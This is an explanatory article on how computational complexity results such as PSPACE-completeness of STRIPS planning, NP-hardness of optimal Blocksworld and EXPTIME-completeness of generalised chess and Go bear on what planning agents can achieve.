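# Computational complexity bounds on planning and the behaviour of AI agents

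## What a complexity bound says about an agent

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory or other resources a computer needs to solve a problem, and how that amount grows as the problem gets larger. Its proofs show that some problems have a fast method and that others cannot have one. An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and acts towards a goal. Much of its work is planning, which means finding a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing them, that reaches the goal from a given start. The proofs apply to agents as they do to any other program, and researchers have drawn strong conclusions from them about what agents can never do. Whether such a conclusion follows depends on exactly what was proved.

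### Problems, instances and growth

In complexity theory, a problem is a general question with blanks to fill in, such as "What is the shortest route from a given start to a given destination on a given map?" Filling in the blanks with a particular map, start and destination produces an instance. The input is the string of symbols that describes the instance, and the string's length, usually written n, is the input size. Theorists mostly work with yes/no versions of problems because these are easier to compare. For example, they replace "What is the shortest round trip?" with "Is there a round trip of at most 500 kilometres?"

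A program's running time is the number of steps it takes on the slowest instance of each size n. A program runs in time O(n²) if, for some constant c and all large enough n, it takes at most c·n² steps. The notation drops constant factors so that a faster processor does not change the result. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, contrasts multiplication with factoring. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. Splitting an n-digit number into its prime factors took a number of steps close to 2 raised to the cube root of n, using the fastest method known when he wrote.

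The most important distinction in the theory is between polynomial growth (n, n², n³) and exponential growth (2ⁿ). At a billion steps per second, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps finishes in about one second when n is 30, 36 years when n is 60 and 40 trillion years when n is 100. A method that takes n² steps finishes in a hundredth of a millisecond when n is 100. With a computer a thousand times faster, the exponential method can handle only about ten more units of input in the same time.

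Theorists call polynomial methods efficient and exponential ones inefficient. This convention is crude because, as Aaronson concedes, an algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be faster than one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps at any practical input size. He defends it on the empirical grounds that the polynomial methods people actually discover have usually turned out to be usable, while the exponential ones usually have not.

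A worst-case bound describes the hardest instances of each size and doesn't establish how hard typical instances are. A lower bound rules out a single program that solves every instance correctly and quickly. It doesn't show that any particular instance is hard for every program, because a trivial program can store the answer to that instance.

### Reductions and completeness

Theorists usually prove that a problem is hard by reduction, an efficient translation of one problem into another. For example, one problem, which we can call the road problem, asks whether a traveller can visit every town on a map exactly once and return home using only existing roads. The travelling salesman problem gives a distance for every pair of towns and asks whether some round trip through all of them fits within a length limit. A short program can turn any road map into a travelling salesman instance by setting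 the distance between two towns to 1 if a road joins them and 2 if none does, and setting the limit to the number of towns. A round trip through 50 towns has 50 legs, so it fits a limit of 50 only if every leg has length 1 and follows a real road. A fast program for the travelling salesman problem would therefore give a fast program for the road problem, so if the road problem is hard, the travelling salesman problem must be at least as hard.

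A complexity class contains the problems that can be solved within given resource limits. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. Five classes come up often in work on agents.

| Class | What suffices to solve its problems | An example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Polynomial time | Is there a route of at most 500 km between two towns on this map? |
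| NP | Polynomial time to check a "yes", given a short certificate | Is there a round trip through all the towns within this budget? |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, however long the computation runs | Two players take turns setting the variables of a logic formula. Can the player who wants it true force a win? |
| EXPTIME | Exponential time | Does this program halt within k steps, where the input gives k in ordinary digits? |
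| NEXP | Exponential time to check a "yes", given a certificate that may be exponentially long | Is there a road-only round trip on a vast map that a small logic circuit generates? |

The examples for NP, PSPACE, EXPTIME and NEXP are all complete for their classes. A certificate is checkable evidence, such as a proposed tour whose length anyone can add up. A tour within the budget proves that one exists, but a long search that fails to find one leaves the question open.

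Each class contains the one above it in the table. P lies inside NP because a program that can solve a problem quickly doesn't need a certificate. NP lies inside PSPACE because a program can try every possible certificate in turn, reusing the same memory. PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME because a program with m bits of memory can pass through at most 2ᵐ different memory contents before it repeats one and loops forever. A program that uses polynomial memory and eventually stops therefore runs for at most exponential time. EXPTIME lies inside NEXP for the same reason that P lies inside NP.

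### Which separations are proved

Containment alone doesn't show whether two neighbouring classes differ, but P and EXPTIME are known to differ. The proof rests on the time hierarchy theorem, whose first version Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. To see the idea, suppose a polynomial-time program K could tell, for any program and any input, whether that program accepts the input within some exponential number of steps. Build a new program N that reads the text of a program, uses K to check whether that program accepts its own text within the limit, and then outputs the opposite answer. N is fast because K is fast. Now run N on its own text. If N accepts, K must have output "no", meaning that N does not accept within the limit. If N rejects, K must have output "yes". K is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist, although a slow program can do K's job by running the program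 in question and counting steps.

The same kind of argument separates NP from NEXP, but it does not separate P from NP, NP from PSPACE, or PSPACE from EXPTIME. At least one of these three pairs must differ because P differs from EXPTIME, but nobody has proved which. The difference between P and EXPTIME also means that no polynomial-time method can solve an EXPTIME-complete problem. For NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems, the same conclusion holds only if P differs from NP or from PSPACE, respectively, as nearly all specialists believe.

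That belief was still unproved at the end of November 2026, although AI systems had made considerable progress in related mathematics that month. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP differs from VNP, with a formal version that a computer can check. The VP versus VNP question is an algebraic analogue of P versus NP and concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to evaluate certain polynomials. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P differs from NP at 96 per cent, one point higher than before the two proofs. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reported that no mathematician had yet gone through all of Anthropic's proof by hand, and cited an Oxford researcher's view that P versus NP itself will need new methods. Even a proof that P equals NP might change little for working systems, because it would not necessarily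 supply a method fast enough to use. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, make this point about encryption, and it applies equally to planning.

### The size of the description

Complexity classes measure running time against the length of the input, so the way the input is written can move a task from one class to another. Suppose a building has 60 doors, each open or shut. Sixty yes/no variables fit on one line, but they describe 2⁶⁰ possible states, about 10¹⁸. A planner that searches outward from the current state and looks at each state once does work proportional to the number of states. That planner counts as efficient if the input lists every state and the moves between them, but it takes exponential time if the input is the line of 60 names plus a few rules about which button moves which door. At a billion states per second, it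 could need 36 years for 60 doors and 37,000 years for 70.

A compact description of a planning task gives variables and action rules instead of listing every state, and the number of possible states can be exponential in the description's length. Nearly every realistic planning task is described this way, because nobody can write out 10¹⁸ states. This difference in form explains why route-finding on an explicit map can be in P while planning from a compact description is, in general, PSPACE-complete.

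A planning problem with a compact description can be hard, but it doesn't have to be. If each of 60 doors has its own button and the goal is to have them all open, an agent needs to press at most 60 buttons and doesn't have to search the 10¹⁸ possible states. The problem can become hard when the buttons interact, so that opening one door shuts three others.

### Why learned programs fall under the same bound

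A lower bound on a problem applies to every algorithm that solves it. *Computational complexity for hype immunity* (van Rooij, 2026) quotes van Rooij's 2008 definition of an algorithm as a finite step-by-step procedure that, "when followed mindlessly", turns every input into the required output. This definition doesn't depend on where the procedure came from. A trained neural network is a list of fixed numbers with instructions for multiplying them, and the software that runs it as an agent adds a loop, a memory and perhaps some tools. Together, these form one program. Training selects a program from the set of possible programs, and the proof of the lower bound covers the whole set. The proof also covers an agent that calls a specialised solver, because the agent and solver together are just a larger program.

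No agent of any design can therefore answer every instance of an EXPTIME-complete problem correctly in polynomial time. On some instances it must be slow, give a wrong answer, or give no answer. This conclusion concerns one fixed program for all input sizes, so it does not by itself exclude a series of ever larger networks, each trained for a single size. Van Rooij adds that the definition allows no human in the loop, because it requires mindless execution. The conclusion therefore does not cover an agent that a user corrects halfway through a task, since the agent's program alone has not computed the answer.

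### How an agent can succeed anyway

Programs solve instances of NP-complete problems every day, and often those instances belong to an easier family. For example, the input to the NP-complete problem 3-SAT is a list of conditions on yes/no variables, each offering three alternatives ("A is true, or B is false, or C is true"), and the question is whether some setting of the variables meets every condition. With only two alternatives per condition, the problem is in P. If all of an agent's tasks have this simpler structure, the hardness proof for the general problem does not apply to them.

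Accepting a good answer instead of the best one can save a lot of computation. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a travelling salesman problem with 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a tour of length 855,597 on 18 March 2003. By June, researchers had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528, so his was at most 69 units, or less than a hundredth of one per cent, longer than the shortest. Proving that it was optimal took until May 2004, and the full computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on a single processor. A delivery firm would have had no reason to wait for the proof. But when the distances can be arbitrary numbers, even guaranteeing a tour within a fixed multiple of the shortest is as hard as any problem in NP.

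The Swedish case was also a single instance, and a program can be fast on most of the instances it is given but take exponential time on a few. How much this helps depends on where the instances come from. Customers do not choose their addresses to make a route planner fail, but an opponent in a game, or an attacker, may look for inputs on which a program fails.

Sometimes the time needed to solve a problem grows exponentially only with one small feature of the instance. Suppose a museum has 1,000 corridors and the question is whether 10 cameras, placed at corridor ends, can watch all of them. There are far too many sets of 10 corridor ends to try them all. Any unwatched corridor must have a camera at one of its two ends, so a better method picks one such corridor, tries each end, and repeats until it has placed 10 cameras. This gives at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different series of choices, and checking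 each against 1,000 corridors takes about a million steps in total. The time is exponential in the number of cameras but only proportional to the number of corridors. van Rooij defines a problem as fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in time O(f(k)·nᶜ), where f depends only on k and c is a constant. The function f may grow arbitrarily fast, so the algorithm is practical only when k is small. In the museum example, k is the number of cameras, and the method would be useless with 60.

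Finally, the instances may be small. Bounds of this kind describe growth as n increases without limit, and they imply nothing about any one size. Ordinary chess has finitely many positions, so in principle a table with the best move for each position would play perfectly and look up every move in constant time. Aaronson notes that, similarly, if no conversation exceeds 10²⁰ bits, a finite table could hold a suitable reply to every possible history. A table is practical for a puzzle with a few thousand positions, but the one for conversation would not fit inside the observable universe.

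### Five questions for any claimed limit

Whether a theorem constrains a given agent turns on a handful of details, and five questions bring most of them out.

1. What is the input? Testing an 18-digit number for factors by trying every smaller candidate up to its square root takes about a billion divisions. That is polynomial in the number itself and exponential in the count of its digits, and only the digits are the input.

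2. Must the answer be exact? Satisficing planning looks for any valid plan, optimal planning for a shortest or cheapest one. In the sliding-tile puzzle, enlarged to an n-by-n board, a simple procedure finds some solution in polynomial time, while finding a shortest solution is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP.

3. Is the bound worst-case? If it is, the next thing to ask is who or what supplies the instances, and whether the hard ones ever turn up.

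4. Whose computation is bounded, the problem's or the machine's? The simplex method, a standard procedure for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, takes exponentially many steps on specially built inputs, yet the problem it solves is in P, because other methods are fast on every input. Aaronson draws the same line for evolution: a proof that natural selection needs exponential time to produce some function would not show that every algorithm does. Theorems about what a transformer, the network behind most language models, can compute in a single pass likewise bound one kind of machine. The cost of finding a program is a further matter again. Aaronson passes on a suggestion by the mathematician Gil Kalai that an efficient program for human-like conversation might exist even though the search for it would take exponential resources.

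5. Which unproved assumption does it rest on? Many results assume that P differs from NP. Others assume more, for instance the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced 3-SAT algorithms that would be too fast for the hypothesis to be true. Aaronson writes of it as refuted, and lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97 to 95 per cent on that account; Eurasia Review still calls the results claims. If they stand, every lower bound that took the hypothesis as a premise has lost its support, while those that assume only that P differs from NP are untouched.

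## Finding a plan in a fully known world

In classical planning, the simplest setting, the agent knows the exact starting state, each action has one certain result, and nothing changes unless the agent acts. Few real agents work under such conditions, but the setting removes uncertainty and opponents, leaving only the search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Even here, deciding whether such a sequence exists is PSPACE-complete.

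### A planning task in STRIPS

The standard notation comes from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971. A STRIPS task has four parts:

- a finite list of facts, each of which is true or false at any moment
- a start, which lists the facts that are true at the beginning
- a goal, which lists the facts that must be true at the end
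- a set of actions, each with preconditions (facts that must be true before the action), additions (facts that it makes true) and deletions (facts that it makes false).

A state specifies which facts are true, so n facts allow at most 2ⁿ states. To apply an action, a program checks the action's preconditions against the current state, removes its deletions and then inserts its additions. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start state to a state where the goal holds, with each action's preconditions met when it is applied.

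*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) gives an example with three blocks. At the start, block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The agent can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on it. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The task has 12 facts, such as on(C, A) and clear(B), which means that nothing is on B. Five of them are true at the start: on(C, A), on(A, table), on(B, table), clear(C) and clear(B). There are 18 possible actions, and the shortest plan uses three of them.

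| Step | Preconditions | Additions | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move C from A to the table | clear(C), on(C, A) | on(C, table), clear(A) | on(C, A) |
| Move B from the table to C | clear(B), on(B, table), clear(C) | on(B, C) | on(B, table), clear(C) |
| Move A from the table to B | clear(A), on(A, table), clear(B) | on(A, B) | on(A, table), clear(B) |

If the agent starts by getting A onto B, B has a block on top of it and cannot move to C. If it starts by putting B on C, A lies under two blocks. Either way, the agent has to undo its own work to complete the other half of the goal. This task, known as the Sussman anomaly, became a standard example of why an agent cannot always plan for each goal separately.

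### Why plan existence is PSPACE-complete

Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS task has any plan is PSPACE-complete. The proof shows that polynomial memory is enough to answer the question and that every problem in PSPACE can be translated into a planning task.

A shortest plan never visits the same state twice, because the agent could cut out everything between the two visits. With n facts there are at most 2ⁿ states, so any solvable task has a plan of at most 2ⁿ − 1 steps. *13. Computational complexity of classical planning* (Helmert, 2009) uses this bound in a search that stores only the current state and a counter of the steps left, not the plan itself. At each step, the search guesses an action, checks that it applies, updates the state and lowers the counter by one. It succeeds if it reaches the goal and fails if the counter runs out first. The state and the counter, which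 starts at 2ⁿ − 1, each take n bits.

A theorem that Walter Savitch published in 1970 shows how an ordinary program, which cannot guess, can instead try the possibilities systematically with only modestly more memory. To find out whether state T can be reached from state S within N steps, the program tries every possible state M as a halfway point. For each M, it checks whether M can be reached from S in half the steps and then, reusing the same memory, whether T can be reached from M in the other half. Each check splits in the same way until only single steps remain. Starting from 2ⁿ steps, this takes n halvings, so the program must store about n states of n bits each.

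The method saves memory, which is all the proof requires, but it is far too slow to use as a planner. With 20 facts, it needs only a few hundred bits to store the states (a small multiple of 20 × 20), but it may make up to 2⁴²⁰ checks. A search that keeps a list of every state it has seen would finish after about a million states.

The second half of the proof uses a Turing machine, which is an idealised computer with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed list of rules. By definition, every problem in PSPACE has a Turing machine that solves it using a polynomial number of cells. *B7. Computational Complexity of Planning* (Helmert and Röger, 2025) turns such a machine and its input into a STRIPS task as follows.

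1. The facts describe the machine. There is one fact for each internal state the machine can be in, one for each cell where the head can be, and one for each combination of a cell and a symbol it might hold.
2. The start describes the machine before its first step, with the input written on the tape.
3. The actions are the machine's rules. Suppose a rule tells the machine, when it is in state q and reads symbol a, to write b, move right and enter state r. For each cell i, the task gets an action with the preconditions "state q", "head at i" and "cell i holds a". The action deletes these three facts and adds "state r", "head at i + 1" and "cell i holds b".
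4. The goal is the fact that the machine is in its accepting state.

A plan for this task records each step of the machine's run, so a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. The translation is also short. For a machine with 10 internal states, 3 symbols and 1,000 cells, it produces about 4,000 facts and at most 30,000 actions. A program that could decide in polynomial time whether a plan exists would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time.

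In the tasks this translation produces, at most one action applies in any state the agent can reach, so the agent never has a choice to make. The tasks are still hard because the machine can run for exponentially many steps, and unless P equals PSPACE, no method can always predict the outcome in polynomial time.

### Which restrictions make planning easier

Real tasks rarely encode a Turing machine, so Bylander asked how much actions must be restricted before planning becomes easy. In his version of STRIPS, a precondition may also be negative, meaning that a fact must be false. In the table below, "effects" includes both additions and deletions. The middle column is for satisficing planning, and the last is for optimal planning, restated as a yes/no question about a limit k.

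| What the task allows | Is there any plan? | Is there a plan of at most k steps? |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Two positive preconditions and two effects per action | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Any preconditions, one effect | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| One precondition, any effects | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Any preconditions, additions only | NP-complete | NP-complete |
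| One precondition, one addition | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Positive preconditions, additions only | P | NP-complete |
| Positive preconditions, one effect | P | NP-complete |
| One precondition, any effects, and a fixed number of goal facts | P | P |
| No preconditions, any effects | P | NP-complete |

Without deletions, a fact that becomes true stays true. Each useful action adds at least one new fact, so a shortest plan has no more steps than there are facts. This bound lowers the problem from PSPACE to NP. The problem can remain NP-hard because making one fact true may block an action that needs that fact to be false. Bylander shows this by translating 3-SAT into planning. Each variable has two facts, "set to true" and "set to false", and the action that adds either one requires the other to be absent, so the agent can choose only one value per variable. Further actions mark a condition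 as met once the agent has chosen a value that satisfies it, and the goal is to have every condition met. If every precondition is positive, adding a fact cannot block an action, so the agent can apply every action it can until no new facts appear.

Bylander called his results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning", meaning programs meant to plan in any field without special knowledge of it. Planning can be as hard with two preconditions and two effects per action as with no limit on either, and the moves in the three-block example have up to three of each. He expected general planning to split into many special problems, each with its own fast method. The table doesn't show how common the hard tasks are within each row.

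The exact complexity of planning is still unknown when each action has one precondition and one effect. Bylander showed that this case is NP-hard and in PSPACE. He speculated that with one effect and a fixed number of preconditions, the difficulty would rise in regular steps between NP and PSPACE as that number grew. According to Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, Jonsson and others refuted this in 2014 by proving that two preconditions are enough for PSPACE-completeness. Edelkamp and colleagues searched by computer for the one-precondition task whose shortest plan is longest. With 5 facts the maximum is 29 steps, and with 6 facts it is 39, which took about two weeks of computing to confirm. With 7 facts they found a task that needs 50 steps but could not prove that no task needs more. If the maximum always grows polynomially,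 this case is in NP. The numbers so far grow much more slowly than the number of states, which doubles with each new fact, but three values are too few to establish whether the growth is polynomial.

Extending the notation makes planning harder still. Planners usually read action templates such as "move x from y to z" and fill in the blanks. For 100 blocks, the moves in the three-block example expand to 990,000 actions, but this number grows only polynomially with the number of blocks. If a template may have any number of blanks, the expansion can be exponential, and Helmert and Röger list deciding whether a plan exists for such tasks as complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. If facts can also include unlimited numbers, such as an amount of fuel, most versions of the problem are undecidable, which means that no program can answer every instance correctly,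 however long it runs.

### Plans that are too long to write down

A task with a short description can have an exponentially long shortest plan. Take a row of n bits that all start at 0 and must all end at 1. Each bit has one action, which applies only if that bit is 0 and every bit to its right is 1. The action sets the bit to 1 and all the bits to its right to 0, which adds one to the row read as a binary number. With three bits, the agent has to pass through 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111, which takes seven steps. Only one action applies at each point, so no shorter plan exists.

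With n bits, the plan has 2ⁿ − 1 steps, exactly the upper limit from the membership proof. A 20-bit task has just 20 facts and 20 actions, but its plan has 1,048,575 steps. With 60 bits, the plan has about 10¹⁸ steps.

No program can write out such a plan in polynomial time, because writing each step takes at least one unit of time. This limit doesn't depend on any unproved assumption and would hold even if P equalled PSPACE. It applies only to an agent that has to list or carry out the steps. A long plan can still be easy to find. Anyone who recognises the task as a counter can see that a plan exists and describe it in one sentence: keep adding one until every bit is 1.

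### Checking a plan, and asking for a short one

Checking a proposed plan is easy. A program starts from the initial state, confirms that the first action's preconditions hold, and applies the action. It repeats this for each later action, then compares the final state with the goal. For a plan of L steps in a task with n facts, this takes time roughly proportional to L times n. A 50-step plan with 1,000 facts takes about 50,000 elementary operations, which any modern computer can do in far less than a second.

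The time needed to check a plan is polynomial in the length of the plan, which is not always polynomial in the length of the task. A complete plan for the 60-bit counter is so long that checking it would take decades. But if the task limits the plan to a polynomial number of steps, such as n², a valid plan is a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, so deciding whether such a plan exists is in NP. The problem is also NP-hard, because tasks with negative preconditions and no deletions are already NP-hard and never need more steps than they have facts.

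This result depends on how large the limit can be. The last column of Bylander's table also limits plans to k steps, yet its first four rows are PSPACE-complete. This is because k is written in ordinary digits, so seven digits are enough to allow a plan of 1,048,575 steps. A limit brings the problem down to NP only if the number of steps, not just the number of digits, is polynomial in the size of the task.

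A problem whose shortest plan is exponentially long may still be in NP because, as Edelkamp and colleagues point out, some other kind of short certificate might exist. For the binary counter, the one-sentence argument that counting eventually reaches all 1s would serve as the certificate.

A polynomial limit on plan length is often reasonable for an agent in the real world, because a traveller, for example, has no use for an extremely long itinerary. Finding a plan within the limit can still take exponential time, as far as anyone knows, but a separate program can quickly catch any mistake in a plan the agent proposes.

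### Blocksworld: any plan or the shortest plan

The three-block example belongs to Blocksworld, a family of tasks in which an agent rearranges any number of blocks on a table with room for all of them. The number of states, or possible arrangements, grows very quickly as blocks are added. Helmert (2026), in *B3. State-Space Search*, counts 13 states for 3 blocks, 501 for 5, 58,941,091 for 10 and about 5.9 × 10¹⁷ for 18.

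Even so, finding a plan is easy. The agent can put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, note that this takes at most two moves per block, so 10 blocks never need more than 20 moves. Bylander describes each arrangement by facts of the form "block i is not on block j" and allows only moves to and from the table. Every action then has positive preconditions and a single effect, so Blocksworld falls in one of the rows of his table where plan existence is in P.

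Unstacking everything can be wasteful. If 100 blocks form a single tower and only the top one needs to go on the table, the shortest plan has one move, while the simple method makes 197. Gupta and Nau avoid this by leaving a block alone if the whole stack from it down to the table already matches the goal. Their procedure moves a block straight to its final position whenever it can. Otherwise, it takes a misplaced block with nothing on top of it and puts it on the table. No block moves more than twice, and any plan must move each misplaced block at least once, so the result is never more than twice as long as the shortest plan.

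Finding the shortest plan is harder. Suppose A is on C and D is on E, and the goal is to have A on E and D on C. Neither block can move to its final position until the other has moved out of the way, which Gupta and Nau call a deadlock. The agent has to put one of them on the table temporarily, so two misplaced blocks take three moves. In a large task many deadlocks can overlap, and moving one block out of the way may resolve several of them. The length of the shortest plan is the number of misplaced blocks plus the smallest number of extra moves that resolves every deadlock.

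Finding that smallest number is NP-hard. Gupta and Nau prove this by a reduction from a problem equivalent to closing as few one-way streets as possible so that nobody can drive in a circle. They show that deadlocks are the only source of the difficulty, since their procedure finds a shortest plan in polynomial time for any task without deadlocks. The Sussman anomaly, the best-known example of a tricky blocks task, has no deadlock and is therefore one of the easy tasks.

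In experiments, near-optimal planners have handled far more blocks than optimal ones. Slaney and Thiébaux (1996), in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, reduced the time for near-optimal planning to a constant multiple of the number of blocks, and their programs handled ten thousand blocks in a second on the computers of the day. On average, the plans were much closer to optimal than the worst case of twice the optimal length. The optimal planner that Slaney and Thiébaux offer for download in *Blocks World* handles up to about 150 blocks. Since 150 blocks have more than 10²⁶² arrangements, a huge number of states doesn't by itself make even optimal planning impractical. The averages come from randomly generated tasks, and a task deliberately filled with overlapping deadlocks could be much harder.

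The easy half of the result also depends on the table being large. Gupta and Nau show that some tasks have shortest plans of exponential length if table space is limited and no block may rest on a smaller one, as in the Tower of Hanoi.

### How planning programs cope

General-purpose planners have no special method for each kind of task. Many search forward from the start and use an estimate of the distance to the goal to decide which states to explore first. A common way to get this estimate is to ignore all deletions, which planning researchers call the delete relaxation. In the relaxed version of the three-block task, a block that moves is in both its new place and its old one.

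In Bylander's table, plan existence for such tasks is in P when preconditions are positive. The planner adds every fact that some applicable action can add, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the three-block task, the first round adds clear(A) and on(B, C), among other facts, and the second adds on(A, B), which completes the goal. If the goal never appears, the real task has no plan from that state, and the planner can stop exploring from there. If the goal appears, the planner can work backwards to find the actions needed to reach it and use their number as the estimate. In the three-block task, the three moves of the real plan are enough.

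The estimate can also be badly wrong. To apply the method to the binary counter, we first give each bit two facts, "is 0" and "is 1", so that every precondition is positive. Without deletions, "is 1" stays true once a bit has become 1, so the agent needs to set each bit only once. For 20 bits, the relaxed plan has 20 steps, compared with 1,048,575 for the real one.

A shortest relaxed plan is never longer than a shortest real plan, so its length is a useful estimate for optimal planning. But deciding whether there is a relaxed plan within a given length is NP-complete. Bylander proved this even for actions with one positive precondition and one addition. Planners therefore often use the first relaxed plan they find, or another quick approximation. The resulting estimate may be too high, so the final plan is no longer guaranteed to be a shortest one.

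The planner in Bonet and Geffner's *Heuristic Search Planner 2.0* (2001) lets the user accept a longer plan in exchange for a faster search by setting a weight, W. It scores each state by adding the number of steps taken to reach it to W times the estimated number of steps remaining, then explores the state with the lowest score next. If the estimate is never too high, W = 1 gives a shortest plan, while W = 2 usually finishes sooner and gives a plan at most twice as long as the shortest. On some tasks, the planner will run out of time or memory whatever the value of W.

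Planning as satisfiability takes a different route. The planner fixes a horizon of T steps and writes the task as a list of conditions on yes/no variables. There is a variable for each fact at each moment and for each action at each step. The conditions require that:

- the facts at moment 0 match the start, and those at moment T include the goal
- an action happens only if its preconditions hold just before it, and its effects hold just after
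- a fact changes only if some action changes it
- at most one action happens at each step.

For the three-block task with a horizon of T = 3 steps, this gives 12 × 4 = 48 variables for facts and 18 × 3 = 54 for actions. A program called a SAT solver then searches for a setting of the variables that meets every condition. If it finds such a setting, the action variables that are true give the plan. If it proves that there is none, the planner raises T by one and tries again. When the planner starts from T = 0, the first plan it finds is a shortest one.

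Many planners of this kind allow several actions in the same step if they don't interfere with one another, which shortens both the horizon and the list of conditions. In a second article, Bonet and Geffner (2001) contrast this optimal parallel planning with their own approach, which looks for one action at a time and doesn't require the plan to be optimal. A parallel plan with the fewest steps may still contain more actions than necessary.

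The satisfiability approach offers no practical way to prove that a task has no plan. A failed search at T = 30 does not rule out a plan of 31 steps, and ruling out every plan might require raising T to 2ⁿ − 1. Even for the 20-bit counter, which does have a plan, the formula would need about 42 million variables before the solver could find it. A better encoding cannot remove this problem in general. Helmert and Röger point out that, unless NP equals PSPACE, no polynomial translation can turn every planning task into an instance of a problem in NP, such as satisfiability.

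## Chess and Go, where perfect play is intractable

Unlike a classical planner, which chooses every action in its plan, a chess player chooses only every second move. A winning strategy therefore needs an answer to every move the opponent might make. For chess and Go on boards of any size, deciding whether a player can force a win is EXPTIME-complete. This means no polynomial-time program can play either game perfectly on every board, although programs do beat the best human players at both.

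### What the theorems state

Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved the chess theorem in 1981. They enlarged the board to n×n squares because the size of the input has to be able to grow. In *Playing Games with Algorithms*, Demaine and Hearn explain that each side still has one king, while the numbers of pawns, bishops, rooks and queens grow as a fractional power of n. The input is an arbitrary position, and the question is who can force checkmate.

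Exponential time is enough to work out the result of perfect play from any position in chess on an n × n board. Each square is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are at most 13 to the power n² arrangements. A program can list them all, mark every checkmate as lost for the player to move, and work backwards. It marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if the player has legal moves but all of them lead to positions that are won for the opponent. When it can add no more marks, the remaining positions are draws.

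To prove that chess is also EXPTIME-hard, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein translated a logic game into it. Zhang (2022), in *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems*, outlines the translation:

1. In the logic game, each player owns some true/false variables and must change exactly one of them per turn. Each player also has a formula, and a player whose move makes their own formula true loses.
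2. The chess position has a separate group of pieces for each variable. Moving a rook within the group represents changing the variable.
3. If Black makes a losing change, White's queens can leave these groups by exits that match the current values. One of them can then reach the black king and checkmate it. The same holds with the colours reversed.

White can therefore force checkmate exactly when the first player can force a win in the logic game. Players can change the same variable repeatedly, so a game may last for exponentially many moves. If they could set each variable only once, the game would end quickly and the problem would drop to PSPACE.

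J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that Go is EXPTIME-complete under Japanese rules. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. In a position called a ko, the two players could keep recapturing a single stone forever, so the rules require a player to move elsewhere before retaking it. Robson's proof uses positions with many kos at once.

These lower bounds need no unproved assumption, but they do depend on how the rules treat long games.

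| Game on an n×n board | Rule against endless play | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Chess or checkers | None | EXPTIME-complete |
| Chess or checkers | Draw after a polynomial number of moves without progress | PSPACE-complete |
| Chess or checkers | No position may occur twice | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Go | Japanese ko rule | EXPTIME-complete |
| Go | No position may occur twice (Chinese rules) | PSPACE-hard and in EXPSPACE; exact class unknown |

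Tournament chess has a draw rule that takes effect after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. If this limit grows polynomially with the size of the board, chess is only PSPACE-complete, so it is intractable only if P differs from PSPACE, which is believed but unproved. The unconditional proof of intractability is for chess without the 50-move rule.

Forbidding repeated positions makes every game finite, but it can also make the problem harder, because the legality of a move then depends on all earlier positions, and a program may have to remember exponentially many of them. In *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*, Bläser and Czerner (2026) made the first progress on this version of Go in more than 40 years by proving it EXPSPACE-complete when the input includes a small logic circuit that recognises the positions already played. Its complexity remains open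 when the input contains only the board.

### Why ordinary boards are a separate matter

These theorems bound how difficulty grows with board size, so they imply nothing about a single size, such as the standard 8×8 chessboard or 19×19 Go board. They also concern arbitrary positions. Lichtenstein and Sipser proved an earlier, weaker result about Go in *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard* and noted that it has no direct bearing on play from an empty board. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein suspected that players would struggle to reach the chess positions in their proof. Hearn, who had tried to classify the complexity of Go under the no-repetition rule, told a mailing list for Go programmers that he doubted such questions were relevant to computer Go.

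Researchers have solved some games on fixed boards. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2007 that ordinary 8×8 checkers is a draw with perfect play, although checkers on n×n boards is EXPTIME-complete. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) reports solving 5×5 Go, under the rule that no position may recur, in 16 minutes with six threads; the previous best program had needed 5.25 hours with six processes. The paper also reports solutions for larger boards of up to 30 points. On the 4×7 board, Black wins by 28 points under a simpler ko rule but by only 12 under the no-repetition rule. The 19×19 board has 361 points, far too many for these methods to handle.

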